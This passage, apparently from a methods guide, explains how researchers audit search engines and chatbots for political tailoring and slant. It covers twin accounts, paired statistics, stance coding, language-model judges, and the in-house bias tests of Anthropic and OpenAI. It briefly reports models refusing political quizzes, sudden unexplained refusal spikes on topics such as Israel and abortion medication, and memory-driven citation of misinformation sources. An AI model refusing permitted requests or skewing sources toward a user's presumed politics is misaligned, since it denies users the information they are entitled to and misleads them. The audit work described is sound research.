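Identical Google searches can return different results because Google keeps updating its index, its data centres aren't always consistent with each other, results depend on location, and the company tests altered pages on some users. Hannák and colleagues therefore made all the accounts search at the same moment, from the same block of internet addresses and through the same data centre. They also waited 11 minutes between searches, because one search could affect the next. When they searched from Boston for "hawaii" and then for the clothing chain Urban Outfitters, Google added results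 about the chain's shop in Hawaii. With a chatbot, the equivalent precaution is to start a new conversation for every question and check that the chatbot hasn't saved anything from the previous conversation to memory.

The researchers collected their data in 2012 and 2013. When they compared 200 real Google users with fresh accounts, 11.7% of results differed because of personalisation, after subtracting noise. But in tests with their own test accounts, logging in and location had a measurable effect, while age, gender and search history did not.

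In *Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections*, Matter, Hodler and Ladwig (2022) ran 150 test accounts in 25 US cities, with two Democrats, two Republicans and two non-partisans in each. To build up political histories, the partisan accounts visited three to five partisan websites a day and ran three to nine partisan searches, for more than three months. All 150 accounts also ran the same election searches every day. An account's own politics made little difference to the political lean of its results. However, accounts in Democratic cities got more liberal results than accounts in Republican cities, mainly because Google favoured local websites. If all the Republican accounts had been in Republican cities, the researchers would have mistaken this effect of location for an effect of the accounts' politics.

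Ranked lists can vary very little between identical searches. When Hannák and colleagues ran their searches in two matching browsers for a week, the lists contained almost exactly the same pages, though in a somewhat different order. AI-written answers vary much more, since two of them can take the same position without sharing a sentence. Auditors therefore have to compare a feature such as stance instead of exact wording. The next section explains how to code stance.

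### A worked example

Suppose an auditor sets up three accounts on a chatbot. Accounts A and A′ are identical, with conservative views, and account B differs from them only in having liberal views. The auditor asks all three the same 400 political questions at the same time and codes each answer as for, against or neutral. (The numbers are invented.) The answers given to A and A′ differ in stance on 72 questions (18%), while those given to A and B differ on 108 (27%).

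Without the twin, the auditor might report that politics changed the answer to more than a quarter of the questions. With it, the evidence for tailoring is the excess of 9 percentage points. If the two percentages came from separate sets of 400 questions, the standard error of the excess would be

√(0.18 × 0.82 / 400 + 0.27 × 0.73 / 400) ≈ 0.029

or about 3 points. The 95% interval runs from about 3 to 15 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 100 questions and the same percentages, the standard error would be about 6 points and the interval would run from −2.5 to 20.5, which is inconclusive.

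In fact, both percentages come from the same questions, and a paired analysis takes advantage of this. Suppose the 400 questions divide as follows:

| | A and B have the same stance | A and B differ |
|---|---|---|
| Twins have the same stance | 268 | 60 |
| Twins differ | 24 | 48 |

Some questions get unstable answers whoever asks them. The 48 in the bottom right corner are probably of this kind, and they add the same amount to both percentages, as the 268 stable questions do. Only the other 84 questions carry information about the excess, which is (60 − 24) / 400, or 9 points as before. The standard error becomes

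√(60 + 24 − 36² / 400) / 400 ≈ 0.022

or 2.2 points instead of 2.9. With 100 questions it would be 4.5 points, which makes an excess of 9 a borderline result. The auditor would need about two-thirds more questions to get the same precision from the unpaired analysis. The unpaired formula is also wrong here, strictly speaking, because account A appears in both comparisons.

Asking more questions won't help if the company has put account B in a trial of a new model. All 400 of its answers will come from that model, and the auditor will mistake the model's effect for political tailoring. The auditor can avoid this by running several accounts of each kind. The excess also doesn't show the direction of the difference. Account B's answers could be more liberal than A's, more conservative, or less willing to take a side.

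### Choosing the questions

The results of an audit apply to questions like the ones the researchers asked, so the ideal source of questions is a record of what people really type. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues) used 1,508 real queries about baby care and pregnancy, but such records can be hard to get for politics. *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages* (Robertson, Lazer and Wilson, 2018) started with 21 terms such as "Trump inauguration" and added Google's autocomplete suggestions, for a total of 105 queries per participant.

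Researchers can also use trending searches, which Google publishes. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending US queries between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and recorded which ones produced an overview. They ran each query in a fresh browser with no history, so this was a direct scrape with no political identities. Overviews appeared for 13.7% of queries overall, but the rate varied widely.

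| Queries | Number | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|
| All | 55,393 | 13.7% |
| Questions | 4,198 | 64.7% |
| Not questions | 51,195 | 9.5% |
| Two words long | 22,941 | 3.4% |
| Six words or longer | 3,608 | 58.1% |
| Politics | 2,166 | 7.5% |
| Law and government | 2,924 | 9.6% |
| Health | 278 | 26.6% |

Questions that began with "how" got an overview 84.3% of the time, compared with 47.9% for "who". The low rate for politics fits Google's stated caution about sensitive topics, though the company doesn't publish its criteria and health is also sensitive. Wording may explain part of the difference, since many trending political searches are probably just names, and two-word queries rarely got an overview. An auditor could separate the two explanations by comparing political and non-political queries of the same form and length.

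In an Australian study, Shir Weinbrand, a PhD student at the ADM+S Centre, examined more than 17,000 Google results pages from April to June 2025 (ADM+S Centre, *Google AI search summaries vary across political and news searches, study finds*, 2026). Nearly half of the searches on politics and political news produced an overview, compared with 7.5% of political queries in the American audit.

The studies took place in different countries and about a year apart, but the choice of queries could explain much of the gap. If a share *q* of the queries are questions, the American rates imply

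activation rate = *q* × 64.7% + (1 − *q*) × 9.5%

Only 7.6% of the trending queries were questions, and the search engine showed overviews for 13.7% of the whole sample. If 70% had been questions, it would have shown overviews for 48%, though this estimate is rough because political questions may get fewer overviews than other questions. The trending sample was also half sport and only 4% politics, and searches trend when many people suddenly want the news. Weinbrand's queries included longer-running political issues, which got the fullest overviews. Neither study measures how often overviews appear for the searches voters make, which is the rate needed to estimate how many voters see them.

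For chatbots, auditors often write the questions themselves. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) consulted current and former election officials so that their questions would resemble those of real voters. Even then, voters may use more loaded words than researchers do. Other research described by the ADM+S Centre found that Google's overviews sometimes reinforced conspiracy theories when the search terms favoured them. Since chat users in the experiment by Sharma and colleagues tended to ask one-sided questions, an audit with only neutral wording could miss much of the slant that people see. It is better to ask each question in neutral wording and in the words of each side, and to report the results for the three versions separately.

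### Four difficulties with answer engines

In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (2026), Metaxa and Engler use the mnemonic DEEP to explain why language models are hard to study. The models are dynamic, because their answers vary by chance and companies change the models, sometimes without notice. They are ephemeral, because many answers disappear when the user closes the page, and nobody can find out now what the system would have written last month. They are embedded in larger products, whose instructions and filters also affect the answers. They are increasingly personalised, since many products now store information about each user.

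### Personalised: giving an account a political identity

The simplest way to give an account a political identity is to state it in the question. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues wrote 573 questions and combined them with 22 variations, some of which added a statement such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic". Answers changed to some extent for every model they analysed, most for Gemini models, followed by Claude and then GPT models. The method is inexpensive, and the two versions of a question differ only in the added sentence. But few people introduce themselves like this, as the researchers acknowledge, and a model may reasonably treat the sentence as a request for an answer suited to a Democrat.

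Researchers can also imply a test account's politics. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) gave ChatGPT a simulated user's opinions on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, without naming a party. They supplied these through either custom instructions, a setting that applies to every conversation, or memory, which stores facts from past chats. They then asked eight questions on other subjects. Answers to the persona with Republican views mentioned "economy" and "local" more, while those to the persona with Democratic views mentioned "democracy" and "global" more. The pattern was similar for both methods.

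Getting ChatGPT to store the opinions was difficult. It stored nothing when the researchers repeated the statements ten times, so they discussed each opinion with it instead. For the Democratic persona, it stored a view on abortion after eight messages, then stored the views on diversity programmes and guns immediately. For the Republican persona, it stored nothing after 11 messages about gun rights, and the researchers moved on to abortion. The accounts therefore differed in the length and content of their conversations as well as in their politics. With only eight questions and no twin account, the study is suggestive evidence of tailoring, but it can't show how much of the difference in answers was noise.

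Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, avoided this difficulty by planting the memories directly in an open-source test system. Six language models answered questions about the 2026 US midterm elections in 3,000 trials, using a search tool whose results Hagar fixed in advance. A memory that the user preferred a particular publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to be among the first three sources cited. Memories that the user was a Republican or distrusted mainstream media shifted citations to the right. The memory about distrust also increased citations of sources with misinformation or conspiracy theories by 6.3 points, though this increase varied a lot between models.

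Because the search results were the same in every condition, the shift must have come from which results the model chose. The drawback of this control is that nobody uses Hagar's test system to look up candidates. In a consumer product, a memory might also change what the system searches for, which could make its effect larger. The reported shifts are also in which sources were cited, and an answer can cite different sources and still reach the same conclusion.

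Accounts can instead build up a history over weeks, but if a Republican and a Democratic account behave differently and then receive different content, the platform may be responding to their profiles or to their behaviour. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, separated the two on the social network X. They used language models to run 1,120 accounts between 5 and 28 November 2024, with 80 accounts for each of 14 personas based on census data and Pew's political types. Accounts with the same persona followed the same instructions for deciding which posts to like and whom to follow, but some listed a different age, gender or location in their profiles. Average differences in what these accounts received therefore show how X responded to the profile.

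Changing the profile had little effect on average across the personas. But within individual personas, about twice as many effects were statistically significant as expected by chance, and they went in different directions. An answer engine could also tailor answers to some users in ways that cancel out on average. The study audited a social media feed, not written answers, but the same method could separate the effect of what a chatbot user asks from the effect of who the user appears to be.

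Test accounts lack the years of data that real accounts have. Silva (2026), in *Google's 'New Era for AI Search' May Threaten Democracy*, notes that AI Mode, Google's conversational search, can now draw on a user's Gmail, but a new test account has an empty inbox. Robertson and colleagues avoided this problem by asking 187 people to install a browser extension that ran each search in an ordinary window and a private window at the same time. Differences between the results showed the effect of that person's login and cookies. But researchers can't change a real person's politics while keeping everything else the same.

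Location and language are also traits that auditors need to control, even when they are not studying them. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery ran every query from Northern Virginia, so their results may not hold elsewhere. One location is too few for studying local contests. *Algorithmic Misjudgement in Google Search Results* (2024) covered searches from 786 places during the 2022 US midterms.

In an ISD study, De la Fuente and colleagues asked six chatbots 20 questions for each of ten US states, in English and Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers. Fifteen of the 20 were ordinary voter questions on topics such as registration and postal voting. On these, 71% of the English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of the Spanish ones. The rate for Meta's Muse Spark was 61% in English and 38% in Spanish, and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 it was 89% and 82%.

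The researchers asked each question only once, so they couldn't measure how much the answers vary when a question is repeated. This hardly matters for the overall gap between English and Spanish, because random variation should affect both languages alike. With 900 answers in each language, the standard error of the gap is about 2 points. For GPT-5.5 alone, with 150 answers in each language, it is about 4 points, so its 7-point drop is weak evidence. The true standard errors are probably larger because seven of the 15 questions were the same in every state, though pairing the English and Spanish versions would reduce them. The study measured accuracy, and an answer that leaves out a deadline doesn't necessarily favour a party. But if Spanish-speaking voters get worse voting instructions, that could affect an election without changing anyone's opinion.

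### Embedded: browser or developer interface

Many audits send questions through a developer interface (API), which lets a program query a model directly. This is fast and orderly, but the answers may differ from what a voter would see. De la Fuente and colleagues used APIs for five of their six chatbots, with web search switched on, and warn that APIs may lack the instructions, filters and election safeguards of the consumer products. In the study by Cen and colleagues, some models had no web access and others searched through third-party tools. Hannák and colleagues avoided APIs in their study of ranked search because the results may differ from what users see.

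Using a browser to collect answers captures what the real product shows, but is slower and breaks more often. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery's program typed each query one character at a time, with random pauses, so that Google would be less likely to recognise it as automated. When Google asked for proof that the user was human, the program didn't try to get past the test. It tried the query again later in a fresh browser, up to 20 times. Google also keeps changing the code of its results pages, so the researchers had to locate each overview by its icon and label.

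Mixing the two methods in one study also makes the results harder to compare. Meta had no comparable API, so ISD's analysts typed its questions by hand and used a reset command between them, without knowing whether it cleared everything. They acknowledge that Meta's results aren't directly comparable with the others. If an auditor can use a browser for only some of the questions, it makes sense to run a random sample through both methods. The difference in average lean between the methods then shows how far the API results are likely to be off.

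### Ephemeral: saving the page and its sources

Researchers should save the whole results page, including its layout, links and ranked results, and record the time, place, account and exact wording of the query. Otherwise, no one can check their coding of an answer or score it in a new way once it has gone. Long AI Overviews need extra care because Google hides part of the text until the user clicks "Show more".

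Weinbrand found that Google sometimes displayed a message that no overview was available, most often for searches about political figures and sensitive topics. In seven cases in the American audit, the message was in the page's code but invisible to the user. A program that searched the page for the words "AI Overview" would have counted all of these as overviews. Auditors should therefore record separately whether Google showed an overview, displayed this message or showed nothing, and whether the page failed to load.

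If researchers also save the cited pages, they can check the answers against them. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery used a language model to divide 7,491 overviews into 98,020 factual claims and compare each claim with the sources. They found that 11.0% of the claims were unsupported. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with one another on 1.4%. In politics, about 6% were unsupported.

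The 11.0% is probably too high, because the researchers didn't collect pages from social media and video sites, which may have supported some of the claims. If those pages supported every claim marked unsupported in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to 5.3%. In the climate category, which consisted largely of weather searches, only 48% of claims matched their sources, because the forecasts had changed before the program visited the pages. A political audit could have the same problem with live election results or revised news stories, so it should save the sources as soon as it saves the answer.

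The ranked results from the same page are worth saving too. In the American audit, 29.8% of the websites cited in overviews didn't appear on the first page of results. The cited websites had an average credibility score of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.61 for everything on the first page. But the top result scored 0.78, slightly higher than the overviews' sources for the same queries. Whether overviews use more credible sources than the ranked list therefore depends on how far down the list people read. The lean of a ranked baseline also depends on this.

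### Dynamic: repeating the audit

Google sometimes produces different overviews for the same query seconds apart, as TechSpot reports. Repeated runs show how much answers vary, but they use up time that could go on new questions. If *n* is the number of questions and *k* the number of runs of each, the standard error of the average lean is

√(*s*² / *n* + *r*² / (*n* × *k*))

where *s* is the standard deviation of lean between questions and *r* is the standard deviation between runs of the same question. Suppose that *s* is 20 points and *r* is 10. Asking 100 questions four times each gives a standard error of 2.1 points. Asking 400 questions once each also produces 400 answers, but the standard error is only 1.1 points.

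Adding questions is therefore usually a better use of effort than adding runs, if the aim is an average over many similar questions. Someone studying a single ballot measure needs repeated runs, because the standard error would be 10 points with one answer and still 5 points with four. Running the conditions in random order, as Hagar did, also guards against bias if the model changes partway through.

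The product changes over months. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) reports that AI Overviews spread from 7 countries in 2024 to 229 in 2025, and that the share of Covid queries with an AI answer rose from 1% to over 66%. Studies should therefore report activation rates with their dates. The American audit ended on 21 April 2026. A month later, Pew Research Center's *Google announces changes to Search* (2026) described a major redesign in which some queries lead to an interactive AI interface instead of a list of links.

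Cen and colleagues tracked such changes during a campaign by asking 12 models more than 12,000 questions almost every day from July to November 2024. Some questions were about the state of the race, so their answers should have changed with events. Others had answers that should have stayed the same, and when those changed, the likely cause was a change to the model or the system around it. The researchers found gradual drift and sudden shifts. Some shifts coincided with updates the companies had announced, while others had no known explanation. Most were mild, but they persisted across questions. Companies have since replaced these models, so the study's lasting value is its method and its record of a campaign that no one can now audit.

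Metaxa and Engler want this kind of repeated collection to become permanent. Metaxa's team runs a monitoring project called AI Watchman. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes the project, which asks models to repeat Wikipedia passages on 421 social issues and records how often they refuse. Overall refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%. GPT-5 refused less often than GPT-4.1 on almost all topics, as OpenAI had said it would, and DeepSeek often refused topics sensitive in China.

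The project also detected changes that no company had announced. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began to refuse much more material about Israel. In early September, GPT-5 began to refuse material about abortion medication while the Texas legislature was considering a bill to restrict it, and the refusal rate returned to normal a week later. Metaxa and Engler suggest that such changes may reflect company decisions but accept that their data can't prove it. The project tracks 52 categories of topics on several systems, so a few spikes should appear by chance. Running every query twice on each date, as with twin accounts, would show how large those chance spikes can be.

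Refusing to repeat an encyclopedia passage is also different from giving a voter a slanted answer, and a model could pass all of these tests and still favour a party. To monitor political lean, a project would need to put a fixed set of voters' questions to the consumer products and save every page. It would also have to start well before the campaign, so that it could compare the answers voters see in the final weeks with earlier ones.

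## Scoring which way an answer leans

After saving the answers, a researcher has to score each one to compare it with the baseline. A simple formula does this for ranked lists but doesn't work for prose, and the reasons it fails show what a score for a written answer has to capture.

### Scoring a ranked list

Coders first give each page a stance label. On the voting age, a page might get +1 if it supports lowering the age to 16, −1 if it supports keeping it at 18, and 0 if it does neither. Each label then gets a weight that falls with rank. The lean of the list is the weighted average

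lean = Σ *w*ᵣ*s*ᵣ / Σ *w*ᵣ, with *w*ᵣ = 1 / log₂(*r* + 1)

where *s*ᵣ is the stance of the page at rank *r*. The first page has a weight of 1, the second 0.63, the third 0.50 and the tenth 0.29.

Suppose a list has five "for" pages above five "against" pages. Without weights, the labels cancel out and the list scores 0. With weights, the top five pages add up to 2.95 and the bottom five to 1.60, so the lean is

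(2.95 − 1.60) / (2.95 + 1.60) = +0.30

The weights are an assumption about how people read. If they fell faster, as 1/*r*, the same list would score +0.56. With the logarithmic weights, a list that alternates between the sides scores +0.11 if a "for" page comes first and −0.11 if an "against" page does, so an experiment with a balanced list needs both versions.

Cau and Tintarev (2024), in *Navigating the Thin Line*, used two finer measures based on labels from −3 to +3. Polarity bias runs from −1 to 1 and shows which side the ranking favours. Stance bias runs from 0 to 1 and shows how far the list departs from an even spread across the seven labels. A list of only neutral pages would have no polarity bias but a good deal of stance bias. By reordering the same 40 results, they produced some lists with an average polarity bias of 0.09 and others with 0.35, while stance bias rose only from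 0.28 to 0.38.

All of these measures depend on separate items, each with one stance and a position that predicts how much attention it gets. A written answer doesn't reliably have any of these features. One sentence can present both sides, with the second half weakening the first, as in "Although supporters expect higher turnout, the evidence is thin." There is also no good reason to give later sentences less weight, since someone who reads a 100-word answer may well read all of it, and the last sentence often gives the verdict. A researcher could make up weights for sentences but would have no clicks to check them against.

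### What a researcher can score in prose

Several features of a written answer can favour one side:

- **Overall stance** is a single label for the whole text. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, used six labels: only pro, mostly pro, neutral or ambivalent, mostly con, only con, and refusal.
- **Balance of claims** is the number of arguments for each side, or the number of words spent on them.
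- **Opening and closing** are the side a reader meets first and the side that gets the last word.
- **Loaded wording** means terms that one side prefers, such as "death tax" for a tax on inherited estates.
- **Hedging** is a difference in how certain the two sides' claims sound.
- **Omissions** are arguments or facts missing from the answer. Finding them requires a checklist, which the researcher should write before reading any answers.
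- **Choice of sources** is the lean of the cited pages, which coders can label as they would label a ranked list.
- **Refusals** need a category of their own, because a refusal has no stance to average.

Loaded wording is the easiest of these to count by computer. In the newsletter *Rozado's Visual Analytics*, Rozado compared AI-written text with two sets of 1,000 two-word terms. Democrats used one set disproportionately in the US Congressional record, and Republicans the other. The method costs little and anyone can repeat it. But an answer that quotes a party's slogan to explain it will score as if it had adopted it, and a list built from speeches in Congress may contain little about a local ballot measure.

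Refusal rates depend heavily on the task. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer two political quizzes. When Anthropic asked Sonnet 4.5 for essays, stories and analysis on political topics, it refused only 3% of the time. Answering a quiz requires the model to give its own opinion, which it may decline to do while still helping with other requests. The difference between refusal rates for matching requests from the two sides is the useful figure for measuring lean.

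### One answer, ten measurements

Suppose an answer engine gives this invented reply to "Should the voting age be lowered to 16?":

> Supporters say that votes at 16 would give young people a say in decisions that will affect them for decades. They argue that people who vote early keep the habit. Some also point out that many 16-year-olds work and pay tax. However, 16-year-olds know less about politics than older voters and are more easily swayed by their parents and teachers. Most countries have set the voting age at 18, and there is no reason to rush into a change.

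The answer cites three pages, two from a campaign for votes at 16 and one from a parliamentary library. The researcher's checklist has six arguments for lowering the voting age and three for keeping it. The table uses equal treatment of the two sides as the baseline.

| Measure | Result | Direction of lean |
|---|---|---|
| Claims, leaving out the last sentence | 3 for lowering, 2 against | Lowering |
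| Claims, counting the last sentence as two | 3 for lowering, 4 against | Keeping 18 |
| Words | 41 for lowering, 40 against | None |
| Opening | Case for lowering | Lowering |
| Closing | Case against | Keeping 18 |
| Hedging | Attributes the case for lowering to supporters, states the case against as fact | Keeping 18 |
| Loaded wording | "Swayed", "rush" | Keeping 18 |
| Omissions | Covers 3 of 6 arguments for lowering, 2 of 3 against | Keeping 18 |
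| Sources | 2 campaign pages for lowering, 1 neutral page | Lowering |
| Overall stance | Mostly against lowering | Keeping 18 |

Counting claims can show the answer leaning either way, depending on whether a coder treats the fact that most countries use 18 as an argument or as background. Two careful coders could disagree about that. By word count, the answer is almost perfectly balanced, but most readers would probably take it as advice to leave the law alone.

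Adding up the rows would give a link the same weight as the closing verdict, which makes little sense without evidence on how much each one affects readers. It is better to name one main measure in advance and report the others beside it. Overall stance is usually the best choice because it reflects the whole text, including the way the last sentence undercuts the first three. However, it depends on the scorer's judgement, so the choice of scorer matters.

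### Trained coders and panels of readers

Trained coders follow written rules to label which way each answer leans. To check the labels, two coders usually label the same answers without seeing each other's work. Krippendorff's alpha measures how much they agree beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, by the evaluation organisation Forum AI, two experts judged whether about 160 chatbot responses were neutral. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.72. Alpha was 0.65 for whether about 100 responses leaned left, right or neither way, just under the 0.67 that Forum AI treats as acceptable. The margins of error overlap, but experts seem to find it at least as hard to agree on the direction of a slant as on whether there is one. A senior expert settled the disagreements, so each response has one label,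 but the labels don't show that some cases were close.

Researchers can instead measure perceived slant by asking a panel of ordinary readers. In the largest such study, Andrew Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer put 30 political questions to 24 language models in 2025 and asked Americans to compare pairs of anonymous answers. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, people saw nearly all of the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

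Hall's essay *AI's Political Architecture* reports results by party for five major models. Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats and independents did, but Democrats also saw it in three of the five. All three groups rated answers higher in quality when they considered them unslanted. This agreement across parties is good evidence that readers were responding to something in the text, and not just that Republicans call anything left-wing, but it doesn't show that the text was wrong or incomplete.

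Perceptions also depend on when the panel is run. In the run published in May 2025, readers rated OpenAI's models the most slanted. In a run from late summer, they rated xAI's Grok the most slanted. Google's Gemini was rated the most neutral in the May run and was the only major model not rated noticeably left-leaning in the later one. Repeating a panel of this size whenever a company updates a product is expensive, so most recent audits use language models for scoring.

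### Language models as judges

A researcher gives the judge model a question, an answer and a scoring guide, and it returns a label or number. To check the judge, people score a sample of the same texts. How well the two agree depends on the material:

- *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) compared models with human coders on 250 news segments. Three closed models, from OpenAI, Google and xAI, accounted for 82% to 84% of the variation in human scores, and two open-weight models for about 75%.
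- *Framing the Narrative* (2026) had three people and three models rate 200 AI-written responses. The middle human rating and the middle model rating had a correlation of 0.85, and they fell on the same side of neutral 80.5% of the time.
- *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) used 100 responses of the kind on which its judges agreed least. The correlation between the average human and average model ratings was only 0.626.

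Human raters also disagree with one another. In *Framing the Narrative*, the average correlation was 0.77 between two human raters and 0.79 between two model judges, so a model can't reasonably be expected to match a single human coder much better than that. But slanted television news is probably easier to score than a cautious chatbot answer, so a judge that does well on news needs testing again on chatbot answers.

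Raw agreement can flatter a judge when most answers belong in one category. For its even-handedness test, Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the same verdict on 92% of pairs of replies. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each judge passes 90% of pairs, they will both pass 81% and both fail 1% by chance, which is 82% agreement. With observed agreement of 92%, kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. Anthropic reports 0.55 and describes it as moderate. It also reports 85% agreement between human graders in a similar test and argues that this is a fairer standard than a perfect score.

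High overall agreement between judges can also hide poor agreement on a single topic. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), two judges labelled 27,828 answers and agreed on 93.9% of them. Their stance scores had a correlation of 0.923 overall but only 0.400 on gun control. Correlation also falls when nearly all the answers have similar scores, so the judges may have disagreed less on gun control than the 0.400 suggests. On climate change, they often disagreed about whether stating the scientific consensus counts as taking a position. A better judge wouldn't settle that disagreement, because it is about which baseline to use.

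### Detecting a judge's own lean

Judges can agree with each other because they share a lean, so one way to check for a shared lean is to have them score texts whose lean is already known. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) used three judges, from xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, and a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left). On average, the judges gave a clearly left-leaning text 50.1 and a clearly right-leaning one −62.3. They gave a balanced text an average of 15.5, with very little difference between judges.

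If that 15.5 is the judges' error, subtracting it would lower Claude's average score in Khetan and Khetan from 24.8 to about 9, and Grok's from −7.8 to about −23. But there was only one balanced text, which may have leaned a little itself, and the error may differ between kinds of text. A proper calibration would use dozens of control texts that people on both sides had accepted as balanced.

Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found a similar tendency in models classifying news articles, which often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. The models also correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. The errors on neutral text in these two studies would make a balanced answer look more left-wing than it is. One might expect the opposite error from a judge with left-wing views, which might rate left-wing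 text as closer to neutral than it is.

Another check uses mirror images. The researcher rewrites a text so that each side gets the treatment the other had, and scores both versions. If the judge adds the same error *b* to every score, then

*b* = (score of original + score of mirror image) / 2

For example, scores of +1.2 and −0.8 imply an error of +0.2 and a true lean of 1.0 in each direction. When a judge compares two answers, the researcher should also swap their order, in case the judge favors whichever comes first.

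It also helps to choose judges with different origins. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) used one each from China, the EU and the US, none from a developer whose models were being tested. The judges agreed closely, with an alpha of 0.91 for one type of prompt and 0.82 for the other. They agreed least on Russia and Ukraine, and the Chinese judge, from DeepSeek, differed most from the other two. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, by contrast, both judges were among the six systems being tested, and either could exclude an answer from the stance analysis.

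Forum AI argues that judges need expert guidance as well. On F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses, its guided judge scored 0.86 for deciding whether responses were neutral and 0.79 for identifying the direction of lean. In a separate test on the quality of cited sources, the guided judge's agreement with experts about bad sources was 0.79 (Cohen's kappa), compared with 0.03 and 0.30 for two AI coding agents that had to write their own scoring rules. The comparison favoured Forum AI, because the agents had to guess what its experts meant by a bad source. Giving an ordinary model the experts' written rules would show how much of the gap comes from the rules and how much from the calibration.

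### How Anthropic and OpenAI test their own models

Both companies published automated tests of political bias in late 2025. Anthropic's uses mirror-image pairs and works as follows:

1. Researchers write 1,350 pairs of opposing requests, such as requests to argue for each party's healthcare policy. The pairs cover 150 topics and nine types of task, and focus on US politics.
2. The model under test replies to both requests.
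3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compares the replies and chooses between "A is better", "B is better" and "similarly helpful". If it gives "similarly helpful" a probability above 50%, the pair counts as even-handed.
4. The same grader scores each reply separately for refusals and for how far it acknowledges the other side, from 1 for a confident argument to 5 for one buried in caveats.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported even-handedness scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. The models acknowledged the other side much less often, Opus 4.1 in 46% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. The test conditions weren't quite equal, because Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their companies' standing instructions and GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any.

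The headline score doesn't show which party the answers favour. A score of 95% leaves about 68 failed pairs, which might be split evenly between the parties or all favour one of them. The grader's choice between A and B contains this information, so publishing the split would make the test much more useful for measuring lean.

Llama's low score also depends on the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one reply was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user asked, or in which one side's argument was noticeably weaker. Claude, grading with the same instructions, failed such pairs. In its April 2026 update, Anthropic said it was working with three outside organisations on a broader review of how its models handle political conversations and freedom of expression.

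OpenAI instead tests whether a loaded question biases the answer. Its test set covers 100 topics, with five versions of each question, for about 500 questions in all. GPT-5 thinking grades each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing without good reason. It then gives an overall score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased.

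OpenAI's older models had bias scores as high as 0.138, where higher is worse, and GPT-5 scored about 30% lower than those models. Answers to neutral questions showed little or no bias. Strongly worded liberal questions biased the answers more than strongly worded conservative ones. The total score doesn't show which way an answer leans, because flattering either side or refusing to answer can worsen it.

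The two tests could rank the same models differently. A model that wrote equally impassioned essays for both parties on request would do well on Anthropic's main measure. If it answered loaded questions just as passionately, OpenAI's grader would penalise it for amplifying the user's view. In both cases, the company that built the model also wrote the questions, set the standard and supplied the main grader. Hall objects to this arrangement in *AI's Political Architecture* and reports that models' grades often differ from what the public perceives. Anthropic has at least published its questions and grading instructions, so outsiders can rerun the test with another grader.

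### Two audits around elections

Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, counted how often each political side was mentioned and did not judge tone. In the week before the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections, they collected about 4,360 results pages from four search engines and about 200 answers from ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. The queries were neutral, such as "who should I vote for". The researchers counted mentions of parties, politicians and issues only in the headlines and web addresses of search results, but in the full text of chatbot answers.

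In Europe, the radical right's share of Google's mentions was 30 percentage points above its share in the polls, 32 above its previous election result and 17 above its share of media coverage. Its share of ChatGPT's mentions was also above its polling and past results, but not above its share of media coverage. In the US, 83% of the issues in Google's results mattered more to Republican voters. Excluding the economy, a widely shared concern, reduced this to 62%. ChatGPT's choice of issues was closer to the public's priorities.

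These results count mentions, so they don't necessarily contradict the many studies that find a left-wing lean in language models. A headline warning about the rise of the far right counts as a mention of the far right. Damião and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assess tone, but argue that visibility affects votes regardless. That may be true for a small party that few voters have heard of, but the argument is weaker when most of the coverage is hostile, and the data can't show how much of it was. The result is best described as extra visibility for the radical right, which could help or harm it.

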